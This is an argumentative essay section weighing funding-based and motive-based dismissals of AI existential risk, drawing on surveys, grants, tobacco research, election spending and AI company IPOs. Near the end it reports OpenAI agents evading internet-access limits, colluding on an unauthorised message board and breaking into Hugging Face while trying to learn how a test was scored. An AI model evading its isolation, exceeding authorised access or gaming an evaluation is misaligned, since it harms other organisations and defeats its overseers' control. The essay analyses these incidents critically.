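### Surveys and forecasters

A survey can show whether a few famous people hold unusual views. In late 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. According to *There's a 5% chance of AI causing humans to go extinct*, in Case Western Reserve's The Daily, a majority of them saw some chance that superhuman AI would cause extinction. The median estimate was 5% for human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of control over the future.

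The sample is useful here mainly because it extended well beyond the field of AI safety. But only about 15% of the people invited took part, and those who worry about AI may have been more willing to respond. If none of the people who ignored the invitation were worried, the proportion of worried researchers would fall from more than half to less than a tenth. That assumption is surely too extreme, but we can't tell by how much from the survey alone. AI Impacts also has close ties to the rationalist movement, so a critic may want to examine how it worded the questions. Researchers who publish on AI also aren't necessarily good at predicting extinction.

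In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-term questions about politics and economics, to estimate various risks. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

The superforecasters had qualified through their accuracy in earlier contests, not their interest in AI, so selection into the field can't have raised their estimates. Their much lower figure is some evidence that selection raised the specialists' estimates. This evidence is not conclusive, because the superforecasters knew less about AI and had earned their records on questions that resolved within a year or two. They also made these forecasts before ChatGPT's release, and AI has improved a great deal since.

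Selection may explain much of the gap between 0.38% and 3%, or between either figure and the much higher ones common in AI safety. It doesn't explain why most of the researchers who answered the larger survey took the possibility seriously, unless those who answered were very different from those who didn't. To test whether the movements also explain that result, a critic could survey a random sample of AI researchers, pay them enough that nearly all reply, and ask where they first came across the argument.

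## Dismissals of AI risk that cite funding

People who go into AI safety because they already fear the technology still need funding, much of which has come from a single foundation. The invented critic who cites funding says these researchers "live on grants from a few rich donors who already believe in it" and concludes that their work is worthless. Politico published the best-known real version of this charge in October 2023, though most of the people it quoted drew a narrower conclusion.

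### Politico and the congressional fellows

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) reported that the foundation Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Most of the foundation's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy paid the fellows through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit it had effectively created in 2022. The three senators who worked most closely with the majority leader on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow.

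The fellows accounted for only a small part of the foundation's spending on AI and related risks. The table lists the main grants Politico described and a later one to Horizon.

| Recipient | Amount | Date | What it paid for |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $30 million | 2017 | Work on AI safety, according to the foundation |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Georgetown University | $55 million, then $42 million | Before its 2019 launch, then 2021 | Launching and running the think tank |
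| Horizon | Nearly $3 million | 2022 | The first group of fellows |
| Center for AI Safety | $5.2 million | Late 2022 | The group's work, some months before it organised a public letter on extinction risk |
| RAND, a think tank | $5.5 million | April 2023 | Research on risks from advanced AI |
| RAND | $10 million | May 2023 | Research on biosecurity |
| Horizon | $11.8 million | 2023 | General support |

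The last figure comes from tax filings compiled by Granted AI, which list the donor as Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, had declined to tell Politico how much the organization had spent on the fellows since the first grant.

Fortune (2023) summarised the story as one of an organisation "covertly wielding influence across Washington". Most of the critics in the article worried about that influence and said little about whether the danger is real. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that talk of extinction would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and threats to privacy. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from. Someone who fears AI can still agree with Skaggs, because senators ought to know who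 pays the people helping to draft their bills, whether or not AI is dangerous.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, came closer to dismissing the risk, which he called "speculative science fiction". But he also asked the right question, "what is the basis for these claims?", which can't be answered with a list of grants.

### The funder since 2023

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, explaining in its newsletter that the new name suited a funder and adviser that works with many donors (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the organization committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly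 more than in all of 2025. Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, gives a total of over $1 billion for all causes in 2025, so about a third went to this work.

Other donors also fund AI safety, but they are less separate than they look. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), a research group's statement about its own funding, names Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and CSET among its main supporters. Politico reported in 2023 that almost all of CSET's money came from Open Philanthropy. Anyone who counts funders to judge a group's independence should also check where each funder gets its money.

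Some future donors may owe their fortunes to AI. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports a projection by Coefficient Giving's chief executive that AI wealth will add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. The projection covers all causes and depends on Anthropic and OpenAI going public. Stan worries that outside scrutiny of AI companies will come to depend on those companies' valuations.

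In 2026, members of Congress asked who was paying for opposition to AI, but their questions were about data centres and energy. *Congress Follows the Money Behind Anti-Data Center Push* (2026), published by the conservative outlet RedState, describes a letter of 22 September from two Republican committee chairmen to the Treasury and the tax authorities. The chairmen wanted to know whether tax-exempt groups with ties to Chinese interests had helped to pay for campaigns against American data centres. They wrote that a network linked to Neville Roy Singham, a billionaire living in Shanghai, had moved $278 million into American advocacy groups. The International Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ICNL) also lists letters in which the House Science Committee raised similar concerns with the Sierra Club and other organisations.

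If the chairmen are right, the groups may have broken tax law, but data centres could still be raising household electricity bills, which people can check by looking at the bills. OpenAI found that accounts probably run from China had spread claims about electricity prices, but it said the accounts were exploiting existing disputes and didn't describe ordinary opposition as foreign-directed. The chairmen also relied on a report from the Bitcoin Policy Institute, which promotes an industry that runs its own large data centres, so by their own standard that report should be checked too.

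### How sponsorship affected research on tobacco and drugs

To argue soundly from funding, a critic needs to compare the conclusions of people who take the money with those of people who don't. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero did this in *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998). They collected 106 reviews and checked whether their authors had ties to the tobacco industry.

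| Authors | Reviews | Reviews concluding that passive smoking is not harmful | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With tobacco-industry ties | 31 | 29 | 94% |
| Without such ties | 75 | 10 | 13% |
| All | 106 | 39 | 37% |

Barnes and Bero also graded each article's quality and noted its topic, date and peer-review status. When they took all of these into account, only the authors' ties to the industry predicted the article's conclusion.

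Because scientists now agree that passive smoking is harmful, one can use the counts to work out how strongly a review's verdict of "harmless" supported that conclusion. Authors with industry ties reached this verdict in 29 of 31 reviews. If passive smoking had been harmless, they could have reached it in all 31 at most. Their verdict was therefore at most 31/29, or about 1.07, times as likely if passive smoking was harmless as if it was harmful. For authors without ties, the same calculation gives a likelihood ratio of up to 75/10, or 7.5.

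By Bayes' rule, a reader who was 50% confident that passive smoking was harmless should have become at most 52% confident after reading one industry-linked review with that conclusion. A review by an independent author with the same conclusion could have raised her confidence to as much as 88%.

The industry-linked reviews that called passive smoking harmless were not evidence of harm either, since their authors would presumably have said the same if it had been harmless. Their conclusions were therefore nearly worthless as evidence. The two industry-linked reviews that did find harm are better evidence, because few authors with industry ties would have written them if the research had pointed the other way.

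Sponsorship seems to make much less difference in medicine. Andreas Lundh and colleagues' Cochrane review *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (2017) combined 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies reported favourable results 1.27 times as often and favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often. If half of the other studies favoured a product, about two-thirds of the sponsored ones would.

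The sponsored studies did no worse on the usual checks of method and did better on blinding, which keeps people in a trial from knowing who gets which treatment. The difference in findings may come from choices that those checks miss, such as testing a new drug against too low a dose of an old one. A more innocent explanation is that companies pay for trials of drugs they have good reason to think will work. But that can't fully explain the difference, because sponsored studies' conclusions also agreed less often with their own results.

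### Whether these results carry over to AI risk

Industry-linked authors were about seven times as likely as others to call passive smoking harmless, while sponsored medical studies were only about a third more likely than others to reach a favourable conclusion. Because these figures differ so much, a critic of AI safety who cites one of them has to explain why his own case resembles the one it came from.

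A funder can put pressure on a researcher's conclusions without having anything to sell. Unlike a tobacco company, which loses money if its product turns out to be harmful, a donor who fears that AI will kill everyone has good reason to welcome evidence that it won't. But people who have given a fortune to a cause don't always welcome the news that it was unnecessary. A researcher may also suspect that a reassuring result would lose her the next grant, whatever the donor would really do.

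The critic should also work out whether the funding encourages grantees to exaggerate the risk or play it down. Politico reported that Moskovitz had joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021, and he told the newspaper that any returns would go to philanthropy. Even so, if grants come to depend on the value of AI companies, as Stan expects, grantees may have a reason to play down the danger. Citing the same donors to explain both alarm and reassurance doesn't show why a grantee would express one rather than the other.

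AI risk may leave more room for bias than passive smoking did. Reviewers of the research on passive smoking had studies of people who had lived with smokers. Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe depend much more on judgement, so a small unconscious preference could change an estimate greatly even if the person making it followed every rule of method.

However, nobody can repeat the tobacco calculation for AI, because it depended on knowing that passive smoking is harmful. For AI risk, a study could only compare researchers who take money from worried donors with researchers who don't. If the first group were far more alarmed, we would have reason to suspect that funding had an effect, but we still wouldn't know which group was closer to the truth.

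No well-known study compares the conclusions of researchers funded by donors who fear AI with those of other researchers. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, compares technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's, and counts how many AI researchers at four universities had received money from technology companies. It does not test whether the money changed anyone's conclusions, and the money came from companies that build AI rather than from donors who fear it.

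### Paying for conclusions and paying people who already hold them

Even if funded and unfunded researchers reached very different conclusions, the money might have changed what people concluded, or it might have gone to people who had already reached that conclusion. Barnes and Bero's counts don't show which happened, since the tobacco industry could have hired authors who already doubted that passive smoking was harmful.

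Much of the evidence in Politico's article suggests selection. In an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy described its intended candidates as people who shared its concern with global catastrophes and the long-term effects of technology. It also said that the programme valued "ideological diversity", and Horizon's director denied screening applicants for belief in long-term risks. But people interested in catastrophes are probably more likely than others to expect one.

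Jeff Alstott, a scientist at RAND, sent a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to members of a network of policy groups in April 2023, the same month RAND received its $5.5 million grant. He was a well-known effective altruist and said he had already shared the plan with about 40 congressional staff members, so the grant can hardly have given him his views. The case of Paul Scharre at the Center for a New American Security is less clear. Open Philanthropy made a grant for his work in 2020, and he has since argued for licensing. That timing is consistent with the money changing his mind, but AI also improved enormously in those years, and many people without grants became more worried.

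CSET's spokeswoman pointed out that some of its researchers stress the harms AI does now, which suggests that even a think tank with one dominant donor doesn't simply write what that donor wants. Her assurance that CSET has complete independence, like a similar one from RAND, is much weaker evidence, because nearly every institution claims to be independent of its donors, including those whose donors do influence them.

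How listeners should correct for the money depends on which of the two explanations applies. Suppose a doner who is afraid of a dam asks 100 engineers about it, finds five who think it dangerous, and pays those five to write reports. All five sincerely report that the dam is dangerous. But he could have found five worried engineers for almost any dam, so their agreement is very weak evidence that this one is unsafe. The townspeople should ask all 100 engineers and give the five the same weight as the others.

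If the donor had instead picked five engineers at random and paid them for raising the alarm, the townspeople should ignore what those five say now and find out what they thought before he called. In both cases his money has made the danger look better supported than it is, but only in the second has it made the engineers' opinions less reliable.

Funding can also influence researchers who were selected because they already feared AI. A researcher may have formed that belief on her own but kept it longer than she otherwise would have, because her salary, colleagues and next grant depend on it. Showing that she held the belief before the grant therefore doesn't prove that the grant had no effect. She may even have written her first alarming paper in the hope of getting a grant.

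A better test would compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one. The two groups should have had similar abilities and opinions before the decision. If the winners were clearly more worried a few years later, the money probably either changed their minds or kept them from changing. People who miss a grant may leave the field and learn less about AI, so the comparison would need to account for what both groups had worked on since. Coefficient Giving presumably has the applications and could let outsiders study them.

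Researchers could also check, more simply, whether grantees who publish reassuring results keep getting grants, and whether grantees' conclusions go further than their data, as Lundh and colleagues found in sponsored medical studies. If reassuring work often went unpublished or ended a researcher's funding, the critic would have good evidence for his charge.

Until someone does this, it is reasonable to discount a grantee's unsupported estimate of the chance of catastrophe, though nobody knows by how much. Work that others can check needs a smaller discount. Redwood Research, which runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, was one of two groups that OpenAI brought in after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI has its own records and could contradict Redwood if it misreported what the agents did. Anyone who says "their work is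 worthless" is treating that investigation and a guess about the year 2100 as if they depended equally on the donor.

### Money behind the opponents of AI regulation

People who want less regulation of AI have rich donors too. The political committee Leading the Future began work in August 2025 and opposes rules that would "unduly constrain or delay AI development". Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave it $25 million. Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their investment firm, which has a stake in OpenAI, gave a combined $50 million. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, puts total political giving in the 2026 elections, including these donations, at $50 million for the Brockmans and $116 million for Andreessen and Horowitz.

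A rival network, Public First, supports stricter rules. Anthropic has given at least $40 million to an affiliated group, Public First Action, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave Public First $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic specified that its own gifts could not pay for election work.

NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives the networks' spending and results.

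| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41, with two races still undecided | 10 |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary in New York | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Suppose a supporter of regulation says the case against state AI laws is worthless because AI companies and their investors have bought the opposition. This argument has the same gap as the invented critic's. A group affiliated with Leading the Future has run advertisements asking Congress for one national standard instead of separate state rules. Anyone can read the state laws and judge whether they conflict or would be expensive to follow, without knowing who paid for the advertisements.

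As with the grants, the money often goes to people who already agree with the donor. Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California designed two of the country's most sweeping state AI laws before Public First helped elect them to Congress, so its money can't explain their interest in regulation. Leading the Future backed Julia Letlow and Amanda McKinney, two Republicans whose campaign websites oppose "heavy-handed" regulation of AI. It looks as if the donor chose them for their existing views too, but a candidate who knows what a donor wants can adopt that position before receiving any money.

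Leading the Future also supported plenty of candidates in safe seats, many of whom had hardly any record on AI. It can't have chosen those candidates for their views on AI, and may have hoped they would listen to it later. About 85% of its candidates won, compared with 59% of Public First's, but a donor who backs likely winners will have a good record even if the money makes no difference. In the Bores race, Public First spent nearly twice as much as its rival and lost.

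Even if neither network changed any politician's mind, their money may have changed who sits in Congress and which arguments voters heard. Horizon's fellows raise a similar concern, since a senator who has mainly met experts paid by a worried donor may come to think that most experts fear extinction. This is a good reason for disclosure and for the senator to seek other advice, but it has no bearing on whether the fellows are right.

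Donors don't always get what they want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida in 2026, and he then came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders oppose. The spending may still have affected other candidates. Donalds's independence from these donors also doesn't make his views good evidence about AI. Two-thirds of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI would do society more harm than good, and like Klement's politician, he may have been responding to what voters wanted.

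## Dismissals of AI risk that cite commercial or personal motives

AI executives have a more direct interest in what people think of AI than any grantee has, because they sell it. The hypothetical critic who cites their motives says that talk of extinction "makes their products sound powerful and invites rules that would shut out competitors", and concludes that the danger isn't real. These are two separate charges, and evidence for one may not support the other. An executive who warns in order to advertise needs only an audience, while one who wants protection from rivals has to support particular laws, which anyone can read.

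### The charge that warnings are advertising

In 2019 OpenAI said that its language model GPT-2 was too dangerous for general release. It later released the model, and the delay had mainly made people more curious about the company. A columnist recalls this in *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* (The Straits Times, April 2026). When the column appeared, Anthropic was restricting access to Mythos, a model that finds security flaws in software, and preparing to sell shares to the public. The columnist thinks fear sells partly because people trust a speaker who admits his own product's faults, an effect researchers have studied since the 1940s.

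The columnist also calls the evidence about Mythos "unsettling" because the model had found previously unknown flaws in several operating systems. A company can have a good reason to hold back a product and also benefit from the publicity.

When Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he expected his warning to be dismissed as marketing and wrote, "This is not a marketing stunt." In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour replied that insiders who issue such warnings are really claiming that their own work matters more than anything and deserves unprecedented investment. Serazio (2026) makes a milder charge in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. He accepts that the risks may be real but thinks that warnings still help sell the product, because a technology that can end civilisation should also be able to answer emails.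 He counts Coxon's warning as part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not".

If a warning about AI helps sell AI regardless of the speaker's intent, its effect on sales doesn't reveal his motive. A doctor who honestly warns her patients about flu also increases demand for vaccines. Seymour goes further than Serazio by calling extinction a fantasy, and to support that claim he needs an argument about AI as well as one about advertising.

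### The charge that warnings are a bid for protective rules

In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) applied an old idea about American alcohol laws to AI. Baptists supported bans on alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported them because they sold alcohol illegally. Andreessen thought the campaign to regulate AI also had both sincere believers and people who would profit from the rules. Fudzilla (2023) quotes his claim that large companies would make more money if regulation created "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors", protected from start-ups and free software.

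This is usually called regulatory capture. Fortune (2023) explains it as wealthy companies designing rules that only they could meet. The article also notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was against regulatory capture, although he had recommended licences for AI systems above a certain level of capability.

Some eminent researchers joined in that autumn. According to Business Insider, Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain, told an Australian newspaper that the biggest technology companies hoped to use the "bad idea that AI could make us go extinct" to bring about strict regulation. Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) reports that LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, also attacked people who claim that AI threatens extinction.

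In October 2025, David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", according to 404 Media. Sacks also held the company mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

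The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Clark called the charge "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas. A week later, Amodei also rejected the charge and aligned himself with Vice President JD Vance, according to *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025). But agreeing with the administration on other matters doesn't answer a charge about state laws. Answering it means looking at what those laws require.

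### Replies from outside the companies

Scott Alexander, a blogger long associated with the rationalists, calls both charges clearly false in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He gives three reasons, some better than others.

He first says that experts without ties to big companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, who had presented papers at large AI conferences. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe, and 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. As with the earlier AI Impacts survey, the result depends on who chose to answer. But the survey is a good reply to anyone who thinks the worry exists only because companies profit from it.

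Alexander also says that the leaders of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies. Altman, for example, wrote in early 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, and he co-founded OpenAI that December. Profits he hadn't yet made probably didn't cause that opinion. Profits could still affect how often he repeats it now, or which remedies he prefers, just as a grant can sustain a belief it didn't produce.

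His remaining argument, that such plots would be incredibly stupid, is the weakest of the three, because companies sometimes try stupid things. Telling customers that a product may kill them might also be better business than it sounds. Peck (2026), in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, found that talk of an apocalypse was "surprisingly bullish", meaning good for share prices.

### What each motive predicts

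A motive is easier to test if the critic says in advance what it should lead people to do.

| If executives warn mainly | We should expect them to | We should be surprised if they |
|---|---|---|
| To advertise | Warn most vividly where customers and investors will notice | Played down the danger when selling shares |
| To win protective rules | Support laws that burden small rivals more than themselves | Supported laws that spare small companies |
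| Because they believe it | Accept real losses to reduce the danger | Never gave up anything they could have sold |

The timing of the companies' warnings fits the charge that they are advertising. In June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a paper calling for a global slowdown in the development of advanced AI. They also released new flagship models and filed to sell shares within the same fortnight, according to Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (2026). On 12 September, about ten weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei published his essay on slowing down.

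Anthropic's prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential investors, is harder to interpret. In it, the company says that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports. The rocket and AI company SpaceX listed its risks in only 38 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts Anthropic's list at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's.

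Companies selling shares have to disclose their risks, and shareholders may sue over a danger that the company knew about and left out. Anthropic's lawyers would therefore have wanted the warning in the document whether or not it attracted buyers, and whether or not the executives believed it. Much of the list of risks, which looks like a very long advertisement, also concerns ordinary matters such as keeping staff and being hacked.

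*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus by the blogger thezvi, finds that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and plays the danger down quite a lot to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. If the executives thought that talk of extinction sold shares, we would expect the prospectus to emphasize it. The prospectus should have been the best evidence for the charge that such warnings are advertising, but it doesn't support it. The charge could still be true, since lawyers tend to tone everything down.

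The share sale is weak evidence about whether warnings of AI risk attracted investors. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, and they closed their first day just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Investors may have liked the warnings, but they may also have liked the company's revenue, which was $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, about thirteen times as much as in the same period of 2025 (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*).

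One can test the capture charge by reading the laws. In September 2025, a few weeks before Sacks's post, California passed a law on advanced AI that Anthropic had endorsed. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with revenue above $500 million a year, so most of the start-ups Sacks was worried about are exempt from them. This counts against the simplest version of the charge. A more careful critic could argue that the law burdened Anthropic's large rivals more, because Anthropic already did much of what it requires, or that the law makes stricter ones more likely. Either might be true, and a critic could support the first argument by comparing what each company had to change.

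Anyone making the charge also has to specify which companies it covers. Altman's licensing proposal fits it well, since a start-up would find a licence harder to get than OpenAI would. But "Big Tech wants regulation" can't explain why OpenAI's president now helps fund the campaign against strict AI rules while Anthropic funds the other side.

### Whether costly acts show sincerity

Companies can warn about AI risk without giving anything up, so critics often ask what they have given up. OpenAI has delayed some of its work. On 18 August 2026 it announced that it had paused, for two weeks, a kind of training that prepares its newest models for release. In September it paused more work after one of its agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, got round limits on its internet access. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October,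 because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

These delays cost a company money when it is competing for customers, so they fit a sincere fear of AI better than a plan to sell as much of it as possible. But OpenAI's agents had by then broken into another company's systems. A firm that cared nothing about extinction would still have had reason to delay, to avoid a second break-in, the lawsuits that might follow and the attention of Congress.

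Shelving the model after such test results is weak evidence of OpenAI's sincerity. Suppose a sincere company would have a 90% chance of shelving it, and a company that cared only about profit would have a 60% chance. These numbers are guesses, but they give a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so someone who was 50% sure that OpenAI was sincere should now be 60% sure.

A slowdown might even be profitable. Judge, in *Las advertencias interesadas de las empresas de IA*, points out that when OpenAI and Anthropic sell shares, they have to please both shareholders, who want to hear that the market for AI is enormous, and lenders, who want to hear that the companies can stop spending so fast. Talk of existential risk helps with the lenders, because it gives the companies a respectable reason to spend less on computing.

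Judge's suggestion is ingenious and testable. If companies want an excuse to spend less, they should at some point spend less. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with almost $70 billion due within a year (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). So far, that doesn't look like restraint. If the company later cuts these plans and cites safety, Judge's explanation will deserve another look.

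A critic who says that releasing a model is advertising, and that withholding it is advertising too, can't cite either decision as evidence of a commercial motive, because the critic would have said the same whatever the company did.

Employees' sacrifices are harder to explain by the company's interests. Coxon gave up his job. 凤凰网's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026), a Chinese report of a discussion among editors at the technology site TechCrunch, says that one of them, Anthony Ha, distinguished Coxon from executives because Coxon had made a sacrifice for his opinion and they hadn't. His resignation is good evidence that he meant what he said, though not that he was right.

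### Executives who warn and keep building

When executives say that AI could kill everyone, critics reply that they are advertising. If the executives keep building it, critics say they can't really believe their own warning. This is the Houtlosser dilemma, which Wilma faced as a coal director. The executives can escape it in the same way, by treating each attack as a reasonable question and answering it.

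The usual answer to the charge of insincerity is that if one careful company stopped, less careful rivals would carry on and the world would be no safer. In his September essay, which Moran quotes, Amodei wrote that even "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, and he urged the whole industry to slow down. According to thezvi, the prospectus also describes slowing down as something the industry would have to do together.

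This answer is coherent but very convenient, since anybody who wants to build something dangerous can give it. Whether it is true of Anthropic depends on facts about its rivals, such as how quickly they would catch up. It would be more credible from a company that had offered to stop if its rivals met stated conditions and let outsiders check whether they had.

On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei went further and promised that the company would pace its training and deployment of AI, "taking as long as is necessary", and would not give way to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He gave up nothing by promising this that day, and it may have pleased investors. But the promise is specific enough for him to break. The Tech Portal reports that the co-founders together hold 50.1% of the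 votes, so they won't be able to blame outside shareholders if Anthropic rushes out a model it has reason to distrust.

A critic is poisoning the well if he can't name anything that would change his mind about AI executives' motives, even their keeping a promise while a rival overtook them.

### What outsiders can check

Outsiders have to take much of what people at AI companies say about extinction on trust. One example is Hubinger's estimate of over 10%, which Ha said looked like a personal judgement, with no calculation that anyone could verify. Amodei warned in September that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. Outsiders can't see the unreleased models he may have based this warning on, so his stake in the matter is a fair reason to discount it.

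The attack on Hugging Face began during a test of hacking ability in July 2026. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published an investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which should have been isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

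Nobody has to trust Altman to believe that this happened. Hugging Face, which had its own records and no reason to flatter OpenAI, announced the break-in four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. METR could examine what the agents had written to each other. OpenAI invited METR in and controlled its access, so METR may have missed something it wasn't shown, but a missing document could hardly show that the attack was a publicity stunt.

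Another TechCrunch editor, Kirsten Korosec, suggested that companies may be showing off, perhaps unintentionally, when they disclose that their models have broken loose, because nobody worries about losing control of a weak model. Her colleague Sean O'Kane answered that the recent incidents looked like the work of companies that don't fully understand what their models do, not like polished publicity. His reading seems better here, because few customers want to buy software that attacks other companies. They disagree about why OpenAI might talk about the attack, but both can accept METR's account of what the agents did.

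The report supports part of the argument for AI risk. It is good evidence that AI systems may pursue goals their developers didn't intend, and some evidence that developers may fail to notice in time. It doesn't show that such systems could defeat every attempt to stop them, and OpenAI did contain these agents. The agents were also taking a hacking test, so they already had tools and instructions for breaking into computer systems. An argument from this attack to human extinction needs further premises about how much more capable AI will become and whether people's defences will improve as fast.

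### The argument that risk talk is a distraction

Seymour makes the advertising charge and also complains that the fantasy of extinction distracts people from the damage AI is already doing. Ha made a milder version of the second point. He thinks the recent loss of control over models is a serious problem, but that talk of superintelligence and extinction can draw attention away from job losses and the energy that data centres use.

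The claim that talking about extinction distracts people is about the effects of such talk, so it doesn't depend on anyone's motive. A warning may or may not distract people, whether it is sincere or cynical. The claim also has no bearing on whether the warning is true. A burst pipe in the kitchen is real even if it distracts a family from a fire in the attic.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out the argument carefully. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

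- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- It lets technology executives dominate discussions of policy while they argue for regulating themselves.
- It lets companies turn public attention to future risks.
- It leads politicians to write laws about future AI.

The argument's other premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts people from dealing with present harms. The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to dispute one of them.

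Torben Swoboda and his co-authors find little support for either. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in 2023, but the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply, and may also explain the growth in worry about extinction. Executives dominated policy debates in the tobacco and energy industries too, but they usually played risks down. In 2024, California's governor signed several bills on present problems such as fake videos and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. The paper also cites evidence that public interest in the ethics of AI held steady or grew while talk of extinction increased.

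The weakest premise is probably that attention to one danger takes attention away from another. This is sometimes true, since a senator has limited time. The paper acknowledges possible trade-offs, for instance if a developer has to choose between removing biased material from its training data and working on a more distant danger. But a rule that lets outsiders inspect AI systems could help with both problems.

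One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against existential risks and organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development. A reader who knows this may want to look for evidence that the paper leaves out. Its evidence dates from 2024 or earlier, before the much louder alarm of September 2026. Someone would have to count articles, bills and hearings to find out whether that alarm has crowded out other concerns, because neither Uuk's job nor Seymour's dislike of AI companies answers that question.

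### Motive charges against sceptics

People who play down AI risk have interests too, and their opponents often mention them. Fudzilla introduced Andreessen's essay by noting that he had "coincidently" invested in AI. Nonzero's *Is Marc Andreessen just flat-out dumb?* asks whether he and others who want to speed up AI are trustworthy, intellectually honest and of sound judgement. Opponents could easily make similar remarks about the rest. LeCun worked for Meta, which was giving away its models and stood to lose from strict rules. Ng runs a fund that starts AI companies, and Sacks is a venture capitalist.

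These facts don't show that AI is dangerous, just as the executives' interests don't show that it is safe, but they do make the sceptics' testimony less credible. An investor in AI would probably call it safe whether or not it was, so his saying so should hardly change anyone's mind. Andreessen's account of why big companies talk about extinction should likewise carry little weight. He is no better placed than other people to know their executives' motives, and his own firm profits when start-ups face fewer rules. By his own distinction, someone who sincerely opposes regulation and also makes money from its absence is both a Baptist and a bootlegger.

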